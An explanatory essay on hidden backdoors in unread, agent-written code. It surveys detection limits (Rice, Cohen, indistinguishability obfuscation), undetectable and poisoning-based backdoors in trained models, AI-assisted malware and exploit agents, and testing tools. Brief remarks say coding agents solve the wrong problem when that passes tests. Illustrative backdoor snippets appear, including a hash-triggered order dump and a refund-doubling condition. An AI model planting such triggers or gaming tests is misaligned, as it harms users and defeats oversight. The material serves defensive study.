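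Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the working environment, because agents will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests. Compiling the kernel was especially difficult because all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini therefore used GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files from the new compiler were probably fine. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on a different part.

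The resulting compiler cannot build every project, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. It relies on GCC to compile the code for one stage of starting Linux on PC processors. By the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted by Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*).

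Few programming tasks suit agents as well as writing a C compiler. C has a published definition, decades of tests and a trusted compiler to compare against, while the online shop has none of these. Even so, the tests would not rule out Thompson's attack, because a compiler that added a password to one particular login program could pass them all and still build a working kernel. Reading the whole compiler would take one person 250 hours at 400 lines an hour. Carlini, whose job was once to test companies' products by breaking into them, found the experiment exciting but was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never verified themselves.

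Compilers like this one could still be useful for security. Wheeler's method needs an independent compiler, and those have been scarce because they are expensive to write. Defenders could afford several at $20,000 each. This one handles only C, so it could not build current versions of GCC, which has needed a C++ compiler since 2013, but it might serve as *T* for a smaller compiler such as TinyCC. Nobody would have to read its 100,000 lines first. A mistake that mattered would most likely cause a mismatch and waste some time, and the compiler could hide a backdoor in TinyCC only by reproducing that backdoor bit for bit.

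## Is there a limit in principle to detecting hidden behaviour?

No practical number of tests can rule out a behaviour that depends on one rare input. Suppose a function takes a 64-bit number, a standard size on modern processors, and misbehaves on exactly one value. Testing all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) values at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A day of random testing at that rate would have about one chance in 210,000 of finding the value.

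A million machines could finish the job in about five hours, but the attacker can make the trigger longer with no extra effort. The same machines would need some 40 trillion years for a trigger of 120 random bits, which is about the length of `blue-heron-4471`.

Reading works much better than testing here, because the shop's crude backdoor displays its trigger in plain text. An attacker can fix that with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint and that nobody knows how to reverse:

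```python
if sha256(name.encode()).hexdigest() == STORED_HASH:
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders")
```

A reader can't work out which name has this fingerprint unless the name is simple enough to guess. But the reader can see that the program checks for a special name, and the next line shows what happens when it gets one. The attacker could encrypt that second line, using the secret name as the key, but then the reader would find an order search that decrypts some text and runs it. The first line would look normal in a login function, because websites compare hashes to check passwords, but it is very odd in an order search.

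A hash hides which input is the trigger, but not the fact that a trigger exists. An attacker would need much stronger tools to hide the check itself.

### Why no program can judge every other program

The best-known limit on program analysis is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does. Two programs that run forever on the same inputs and give the same results on all others either both have such a property or both lack it. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

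The theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as never returning all the orders in response to a name, but not properties of its text, such as containing the word SELECT.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains why. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts` that always gets this right. Then somebody else could write:

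```
program contradict:
    if halts(contradict): loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If `halts` returns "yes" for this program, the program runs forever. If it returns "no", the program stops. The answer is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

Now suppose that somebody had a perfect leak detector for programs like the shop's. To find out whether some program `a` ever stops, they could write:

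```
program t(name):
    run a, and discard its output
    return every customer's orders
```

If `a` stops, `t` goes on to leak the orders. If `a` runs forever, `t` never reaches its second line and leaks nothing. The detector's verdict on `t` would therefore reveal whether `a` stops, which Turing showed that no program can always determine. So the perfect leak detector cannot exist either. The same argument works for any other property that the theorem covers, with a different second line. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, the argument uses the opposite property.)

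### A virus that runs its own detector

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, made a similar argument about viruses, which Cohen defined as programs that infect other programs. Suppose that *D* is a perfect virus detector. An attacker can put a copy of *D* into a program like this:

```
program contradictory:
    if D(contradictory) is "not a virus":
        infect another program
```

If *D* clears the program, the program infects another one, so *D* has missed a virus. If *D* flags it, the program does nothing, so *D* has raised a false alarm. Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always determine whether two versions of a virus that rewrites itself are equivalent. Cohen's definition of a virus is also a problem, because it includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

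However, Cohen also pointed out that a scanner can be written to catch any particular virus, but no scanner can catch every altered virus. A real attacker can evade detection without constructing a paradox, because anyone who can run the target's scanner, or pay for the same AI reviewer, can keep changing a backdoor until it passes.

An AI reviewer is a program too, so these theorems apply to it however capable it becomes. But they only rule out a reviewer that always answers and is right about every possible program. Evans notes that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could also answer "don't know" in difficult cases. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replaced Cohen's question with a weaker one about the risk of security hazards. A program can always answer this weaker question for a large class of program behaviours.

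The theorems also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle run a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. But 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For real machines, the obstacle is therefore the time an inspection takes, and an attacker can use cryptography to make it take too long.

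### Programs that hide how they work

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Programmers have used crude obfuscators for decades to protect their code from competitors. People typically break these obfuscators "within hours of release", according to Amit Sahai, a cryptographer at UCLA, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020).

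An ideal obfuscator would produce code that reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running the program. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Roughly, they designed programs that output a secret when given the code of any program that behaves the same way. Anyone who has the code of such a program, however scrambled, can feed it back in and get the secret, but someone who can only run the program has no code to feed it.

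In the same work, they proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to circuits, which are programs with a fixed number of input bits and no loops. An obfuscator achieves iO if no efficient program can distinguish the obfuscated versions of any two circuits that have the same size and give the same output on every input. For example, one circuit might calculate 2 × (*a* + *b*) and the other 2 × *a* + 2 × *b*. After obfuscation, nobody could tell in a reasonable time which formula the programmer had written.

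An obfuscator can easily achieve this if it is allowed to be very slow. It lists all circuits of the same size that behave identically and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Two equivalent circuits of the same size therefore produce the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which one was the original. Doing this quickly is hard. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient iO obfuscator hides as much as any obfuscator can.

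Cryptographers proposed ways to build iO from 2013 onwards, and others broke many of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that relies only on problems cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. It works for all circuits of reasonable size if four problems are as hard as they seem:

- solving linear equations after someone has added a small error to every answer;
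- solving linear equations after someone has added large errors to a few of the answers;
- telling the output of certain very simple random-number generators from true randomness;
- a problem about multiplying secret numbers in the kind of mathematical groups that elliptic curves provide.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but years of attempts have produced no fast solution.

### A trigger that inspectors cannot recognise

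Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used iO to show that some backdoors are undetectable even under conditions that favour the defender. They described the contest as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest program *f* and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks a trigger, *x*\*, from those inputs.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored program *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but agrees with *f* on almost all inputs.
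4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input, or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can study all of the program's code. If the program has a backdoor, the input they are given is the trigger, which a real inspector would have to find. A defender who could find the trigger from the code could win this game by comparing it with the input, so if defenders can't win, they can't find the trigger from the code either. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the honest and backdoored cases look exactly alike, making defence impossible.

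Christiano and colleagues proved that if the programs can be any circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can detect hidden behaviour noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographic hashes are believed to be.

The attacker starts with a function *F* that uses a secret key to turn each input into a single bit, 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, these bits look like coin tosses. The attacker can also "puncture" the key at the trigger. The punctured key works for every other input but gives no clue to the correct bit for *x*\*. The proof compares three programs, each of which the attacker obfuscates:

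| Program | Output on the trigger *x*\* | Output on every other input *x* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | *F*(*x*\*), calculated with the full key | *F*(*x*), calculated with the full key |
| Intermediate | *F*(*x*\*), stored in the code | *F*(*x*), calculated with the punctured key |
| Backdoored | The opposite bit, stored in the code | *F*(*x*), calculated with the punctured key |

The honest and intermediate programs give the same output on every input, so iO guarantees that no efficient inspector can tell them apart. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ only in one stored bit. An inspector with the punctured key still can't tell whether that bit is correct, because the correct bit looks random without the full key. So no efficient inspector can tell the honest program from the backdoored one.

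This hides more than the hash, which left the check in plain view. But the inspector can still see that somebody has obfuscated the program. In this proof even the honest program is obfuscated, and it only produces random-looking bits. A shop has little reason to accept an unreadable component in its order search, whether or not the component contains a backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the defender would also win easily with access to the full key. They suggest studying defenders who know more about how the program was made. Software buyers could ask for the original source code and the supplier's records of how it built the software.

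### Programs simple enough to defend

Some kinds of program are too simple to hide a backdoor in this way, because a computer can efficiently learn any program of that kind from examples of its inputs and outputs. The defender can run the suspect program on ordinary inputs, train a new program on the results, and compare the two on the suspicious input. The new program usually lacks the backdoor because the examples are unlikely to include the trigger. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

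With unlimited computing time, a version of this defence works for any kind of program, as long as the backdoor changes few enough answers. The defender's chance of failure is then roughly proportional to *d* × *ε*, where *ε* is the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer. The other term, *d*, is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the programs can be. It is the largest number of inputs for which programs of that kind can produce every possible combination of answers. Rarer triggers therefore make this defence more reliable, even though they are harder to find by testing.

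Decision trees have an even quicker defence. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and each route through the questions ends in a "leaf" that contains the answer. Only one random input in 2³⁰ reaches a particular leaf that lies 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is therefore less than one in a million. Suppose a backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in 2⁶⁰. To single out so few inputs, the original tree and the altered one must together ask at least 60 questions about the trigger. The original almost certainly asks fewer than 30, so the altered tree must ask more than 30. The defender only has to count the questions, and raises the alarm if there are 30 or more. (This assumes that every input is equally likely.)

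Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a similar defence exists for Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs with AND, OR and NOT. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that would not be caught by looking for parts that ordinary inputs hardly ever activate. It gives the wrong answer on only one input, yet every part of it regularly receives every combination of values. So even tests that exercise all of a program's parts can miss a backdoor.

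### Backdoors in trained models

A trained model is unreadable even if nobody has obfuscated it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can use this to hide a backdoor. Their general method uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model misbehaves when the fine details of its input contain a valid signature. The attacker can add one to any input by altering it slightly, but someone who only runs the model has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

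For a simpler type of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from people who could inspect all the weights and training data. The attacker used the prescribed training method and data but tampered with the method's random numbers. They concluded that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." However, for some models, they showed how a defender can disable a backdoor without first finding it.

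An outsider who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who supply examples labelled according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, and rely on ordinary training to teach the model that rule. A defender with an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that the defender could not learn in the same way.

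Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved as the attack did. When learning the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the backdoor at work, and may have none until after an attack. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly, as a company that redistributes a tampered model could.

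### From the theorems to real software

An attacker could not use iO on real software today. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier on Security, 2020) called the construction that was new that year "not even remotely close to being practical." *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method makes one slow step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but another step still takes most of the computation, and the paper also describes iO as far from practical.

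According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so an inspector could find any trigger by trying them all. Suegami (2025) acknowledged in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the team's 2025 prototype encrypted only a built-in key, so encrypting the whole circuit would probably take even more time and storage. The team's roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. The function in the testing example also has 64 input bits, and trying every input takes centuries on one machine.

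There are faster obfuscation methods, but they need special hardware. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) obfuscated a small benchmark circuit with little overhead by keeping a secret key in tamper-proof hardware. An attacker who sends the shop a program can't count on the shop having such hardware.

The mathematical assumptions could also be wrong. A large quantum computer could solve the group problem that Jain and colleagues rely on. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of a quantum-resistant iO the main open question in the field, and note that many assumptions behind current candidates have already failed. AI might settle some of these questions sooner. In November 2026, Refresher's *Sú tvoje bankové prevody a e-maily stále v bezpečí?* reported rumours that leading models had made unpublished breakthroughs in cryptography, which might break existing encryption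 or prove it secure. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* found no public confirmation that any model had broken encryption in common use. A fast way to solve such problems might expose these hidden triggers, but it could also let attackers forge the digital signatures that people use to check where software comes from.

A software buyer can answer the theorems more simply by refusing any program that is not in a form they can check. Rice's theorem is about judging every program correctly, which the shop does not have to do. The shop can instead require every database command to be fixed text, with customers' input sent separately, as in the repaired query. A tool can enforce this rule by examining the program's text. It will reject some harmless programs, but the supplier can rewrite them. If the supplier is a coding agent, rewriting may take only minutes,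 so the shop can set much stricter rules than human programmers would tolerate.

However, the rule has to address the specific danger. The blue-heron backdoor would pass this one because its query, `SELECT * FROM orders`, is fixed text. A better rule would require every query on the orders table to include the logged-in customer's account number. For requirements too complex for a simple rule, the buyer can demand proof-carrying code, which comes with a mathematical proof that the buyer's own software can check.

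The shop can also change a program instead of judging it. Evans's proof uses a wrapper that makes a program write only to temporary copies of its files, then deletes the copies. The program can't infect any permanent file, so nobody has to work out whether it would have tried. The wrapper would also discard useful work, so a practical version would have to allow some changes and block others.

Even a strict buyer can't exclude a trigger as long as `blue-heron-4471` by testing alone, and this limit doesn't depend on exotic cryptography or paradoxical programs. Attackers can also still practise against any checker that they can run themselves. The shop can demand a checkable form for its code but not for the model that writes it, because nobody knows how to build a large language model whose weights people can check for hidden triggers.

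## Does unread code lead to undetected malware and more successful attacks?

A company that runs code nobody has read usually also runs a malware scanner. Cohen proved that no scanner can be perfect, but scanners can compare files with known malware or monitor what programs do. How well a scanner works against machine-written code depends on which of these methods it uses.

### How scanners recognise malware

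The oldest way to detect malware is by signature. Once a security company has a copy of a malicious program, it sends its customers the file's hash, or a characteristic run of bytes, and their scanners check every new file for a match. This is fast and rarely raises a false alarm. But changing one byte changes the hash, and a version rewritten from scratch may not share any long run of bytes with the original.

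Rules about the features of code are harder to evade. For example, a rule could flag any program from an unknown publisher that mentions the browser's password file and can send data over the internet. Such a rule catches new versions of malware if they still have those features. But an attacker can disguise some of the features or bury them in harmless code.

Behaviour monitoring watches a program while it runs. A password-stealing program has to open the password file and contact a server no matter how its code is written, so a monitor that reacts to this combination can catch every version. But a password manager does the same two things for legitimate reasons, so the monitor must either allow some suspicious behaviour or annoy people with false alarms.

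Criminals had tools for altering malware automatically long before language models. Most of these tools scrambled or repackaged the same program, and analysts could write rules about the parts that stayed the same. A language model can rewrite the program with a different structure, or in another programming language, with little effort. The new version will usually evade the old signatures and may evade those rules too, but it still has to perform the same harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, so defenders may be able to detect it by its behavior.

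None of these methods would help much against the shop's `blue-heron-4471` backdoor. It exists only in this shop's program, so no security company has its signature. It queries the orders table and sends the result to a browser, as an order search should. Its only odd behaviour is that it returns every order instead of two or three. The shop could monitor for that, and odd behaviour did expose the xz backdoor, but a general malware scanner has no information about how many orders a customer should see.

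### Malware that AI helped to write

In December 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found unfamiliar Linux malware. Their first report, *VoidLink the Cloud Native Malware Framework*, attributed it to Chinese-affiliated developers who were highly skilled in several programming languages.

The researchers then found a directory that the developer had accidentally left open on a server. The directory contained source code and detailed plans for three teams to work for up to 30 weeks, according to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026). But a test report dated one week after the project began described a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Check Point concluded that AI had written the plans and almost all of the code, probably under the direction of one person. When the researchers gave the same plans to a model, it produced code that resembled VoidLink's.

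Analysts had already studied VoidLink closely without recognising that a machine wrote it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* calls the program "indistinguishable from professional team-based engineering." Counts of AI-written malware are therefore likely to be too low, and to consist largely of cases where the author was careless. But VoidLink did not stay hidden for long. By the time of that test report, somebody had submitted a copy to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, and Check Point's research started from that submission.

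Some malware also uses a language model while it runs. Google found two such programs, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, and Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) describes the discovery as the first known case in a real attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers several more. HONESTCUE queries Google's Gemini model for ways to disguise its code from signature scanners. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap.

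Malware that contacts a language model gives defenders an extra behaviour to look for, because most programs have no reason to do this. The company that runs the model can also cut the malware off. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its official store. An attacker who runs a model on their own server avoids being cut off by a model company, but the malware still has to send messages to that server.

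Google also examined two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which contained large amounts of AI-written filler to make them look harmless. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments marking which blocks of code were unused, so the attackers had apparently not read the code very carefully.

In all these cases, the attackers used AI to write their own programs. In none of them did a victim's coding agent put a malicious function into the victim's software. The cases show that malware is becoming easier to write and disguise, but they provide little evidence of how much is hidden in code that companies have accepted without reading.

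### From an unread flaw to a break-in

To break in through an accidental flaw, an attacker must find it, build a working exploit and be able to reach the system. The chance of a break-in is

*P*(find) × *P*(exploit, if found) × *P*(reach, if the exploit works).

Suppose the three chances are 10%, 50% and 20%, which are invented figures, so the risk is their product, 1%. If AI raises the first two to 40% and 80%, the risk rises to 6.4%, although nobody has changed the code. If the shop then moves the flawed page behind a staff login and cuts the last chance to 2%, the risk falls to 0.64%. The same flaw can therefore become more dangerous as attackers get better tools, and restricting access helps.

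There is now evidence that criminals use AI to find flaws. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step, because a programmer had written an exception into the check. Fuzzing and static analysis tend to miss such exceptions because using them doesn't cause a crash, but a language model can detect that they defeat the purpose of the check. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used a model, partly because the exploit came with textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals had planned to attack many victims at once, but Google's warning to the tool's makers may have prevented this.

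AI also helps attackers build exploits for publicly known flaws. As of September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google described one called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. Google found it on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims. But Google did not establish that the system's exploits had been used to steal the data, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out.

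Even a defender's discovery can help attackers once it becomes public. An AI system from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of publication, and five more groups did within a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

The cost of running the best models is still an obstacle for attackers, but some attackers make their victims pay it. Help Net Security describes cases in which intruders broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran up AI bills of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total.

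An attacker's agent may therefore be the first to look closely at flawed code that nobody at the shop has read. If the code is open source, the agent can read it directly. If it is private, the agent can only send inputs and study the responses. The shop starts with an advantage because it can run the same kind of agent on the full source code before anyone else sees it. It loses this advantage if it doesn't run the agent or doesn't fix what the agent finds.

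### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks with AI agents rose markedly from September 2026, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The attackers used software such as ARTEX and CAIRN, free tools that let security testers try to break into their own employers' systems. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the NCSC as saying that some organisations lost services or suffered breaches. Attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or access bought from illicit resellers.

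The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. In some incidents, attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). On 5 December the FBI also warned that attackers were using AI to carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human help, and that their targets since at least October had included critical infrastructure, government departments and law enforcement. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI助黑客加速入侵美国机构 FBI促加强防范* adds, citing The New York Times, that US officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to enter government systems. The United States has not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

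These attacks are evidence that AI makes break-ins faster and cheaper, but most of them may have been unrelated to unread code. The NCSC said the attackers were not using new vulnerabilities, or even known ones that organisations had failed to fix. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that search the internet for exposed systems, abuse the interfaces through which programs request data from each other, and try lists of weak passwords, which are dangerous no matter who wrote the login page.

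The interfaces are more relevant. If an agent builds a website that doesn't check who is requesting data, as DeepSeek-R1 did with its administration panel, an attacker's tool could find the flaw in minutes. However, the NCSC attributes many of the weaknesses to years of neglect, which suggests that older systems account for much of the problem. None of these accounts records who wrote the interfaces that attackers abused.

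### PHP2Shell

The best-known flaws of the autumn were in human-written code. In August, security researchers working with OpenAI found two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. The vulnerabilities, later known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. According to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, the problem went back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, many years before coding agents.

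If PHP ran out of memory while assembling a piece of data, it went straight to its clean-up routine, which treated the half-finished data as complete. PHP's code is public, and Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years. They did not consider it urgent, and they struggled to find a repair that wouldn't break other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. So the flaw remained even though people had read the code and understood at least part of what was wrong with it.

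The foundation released the fixes on 21 October, a day after word of the flaws leaked. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as saying it saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions.

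Far fewer attacks seem to have succeeded. For about a week, the only confirmed successes were on decoys. Then the security company Dream reported that Chinese attackers had used PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to break into 25 servers, some of which reportedly belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. The whole sequence took under 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*. The true number of victims may be much higher, because investigators often need weeks or months to confirm a break-in.

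The millions of attempts are also a poor measure of danger because not every attempt was a working attack. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* examined about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third identified themselves as defensive checks. Hundreds of published exploits for the flaws did not work. Peterson (2026), who reviews public exploits for the security company VulnCheck, describes this as part of a wider pattern in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*. He reports that fake AI-written exploits had become common, and that the most frequent reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code.

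Fastly also found that a PHP2Shell attack contains no distinctive text for a filter to match, because the attacker only has to make a request fail at the wrong moment. Signatures are therefore of limited use against the attack itself, although defenders could recognise the many tools that were identifiable by name.

### Why the number of known vulnerabilities doubled

VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries in 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities, so the increase does not by itself show that AI is making software less secure.

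The 2026 count of CVE entries could have doubled even if nobody had written any new code that year, because an entry's date shows when somebody reported a flaw, which may be long after somebody wrote it. PHP2Shell added two entries to the 2026 total for a problem that dates from 2012. Mozilla used AI to search for old bugs in its Firefox browser and fixed 271 for a single release. Of 433 flaws that Google fixed in a July update to Chrome, its own staff had reported 401, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database*. More organisations can also now issue CVE numbers, and some have been adding old cases.

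CVE records also miss many flaws in machine-written code. They mostly cover widely used products, so a flaw in the shop's own order search would probably never get an entry. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes the same problem with throwaway applications that AI assistants build on demand, whose flaws often never reach a public database. Georgia Tech's tracker relies on public advisories, so it misses these flaws too.

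Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. When the total doubles, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck had identified nearly 500 in the first half of the year. If both figures count the same thing, the monthly rate rose from about 80 in the first half to about 190 from July to mid-November.

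Other lists show smaller increases or none. Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, while the US government's catalogue showed no rise as of July. Each organisation has its own standard of evidence, and a flaw may appear on a list long after attackers began to use it. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate the ratio of exploited to published flaws, partly because the change in who can issue CVE numbers affects only the count of published flaws.

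VulnCheck also looked at flaws that people had found with AI. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of these 1,061 flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck grouped the flaws by how people found them, so its figures don't show whether a human or an agent wrote the code, or whether anybody had read it.

### How to measure the effect of unread code

To measure the effect, researchers would need to know, for each break-in, which flaw let the attacker in, whether a person or an agent wrote the flawed code, whether anybody read it before release, and how long it had been exposed to attackers. They would need the same information about similar software that nobody broke into. Otherwise, a rise in AI-written code among breached systems might only reflect a rise in AI-written code everywhere.

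Even then, a simple comparison between firms could mislead. Firms that don't read their code may also use weak passwords and install updates late, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effects of all three to the unread code. A firm could avoid this problem by choosing at random which routine changes a person reads, running the same automated checks on all routine changes, and tracking what happens to the read and unread ones.

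Break-ins are rare, so comparing their rates takes a large sample. Suppose that in one year attackers break into 1 in 1,000 online services whose code somebody has read, and 2 in 1,000 of those whose code nobody has read. Researchers would need about 23,500 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. No ordinary firm runs that many. A firm could instead have testers attack its services and count how many have an exploitable flaw. If 10% of services with read code and 20% of those with unread code had such a flaw, about 200 services in each group would be enough, but the result would not show how often criminals exploit those flaws.

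National agencies and insurers are better able to study real break-ins. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, an attack on a remote service, phishing, or misuse of a valid account. Phishing and account misuse usually don't require a flaw in the victim's code, so investigators could exclude those cases and ask who wrote and who read the code in the rest.

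## What can automated testing and AI auditors find?

A firm that doesn't read its agents' code can still run tools on it. Suppose an agent writes the online shop a function that calculates a refund in cents from the amount the customer paid, the number of items ordered, and the number returned.

```python
def refund(paid, items, returned):
    if 3 * paid + 7 * items == 104729:
        return 2 * paid
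    return paid * returned // items
```

The function correctly refunds $20 to a customer who paid $60 for three items and returns one, but it has three flaws. It divides by zero and crashes if an order has no items. If a customer claims to have returned five items from an order of two, it refunds two and a half times what they paid. Its first two lines are a backdoor that doubles the refund on certain orders, such as an order of two items for $349.05.

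Static analysis, which can catch the shop's SQL injection, could also warn that `items` might be zero in this function. That warning is a false alarm if the rest of the program never passes the function an empty order. The other two flaws give no grounds for a warning, because comparing and multiplying numbers is ordinary code.

Fuzzers generate inputs and check for crashes. Good ones also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and build new inputs from the ones that reached something new. A fuzzer would try an empty order within seconds and report the crash. It would soon also try returning five items from an order of two, but the function outputs a number instead of crashing, so the fuzzer would report nothing. If orders have up to 100 items and cost up to $1,000, about one random order in 300,000 activates the backdoor. Three million tries would activate it about ten times,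 and the fuzzer would still report nothing.

In property-based testing, someone writes a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. The rule "a refund is never more than the customer paid" exposes the five-out-of-two flaw almost immediately. It would also expose the backdoor if the tool tried an input that triggers it, but a quick run of 300 random inputs has only about one chance in a thousand of doing so. The rule also has to cover everything that matters. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate the method in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* with a test that a sorting function returns its numbers in ascending order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass that test, because it doesn't check that the original numbers are still there.

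Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, like *x* and *y* in algebra. At each `if` it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. A program called a solver then looks for numbers that satisfy the conditions. This method doesn't need luck to reach the backdoor, because a solver can easily find a solution such as 3 × 34,905 + 7 × 2 = 104,729. But unless somebody has supplied the rule about refunds, the tool can't recognize a double payment as an error. Large programs are also difficult, since 40 independent `if` statements create more than a trillion routes through a program. And a solver can't reverse a cryptographic hash, so it would not find a trigger hidden behind one.

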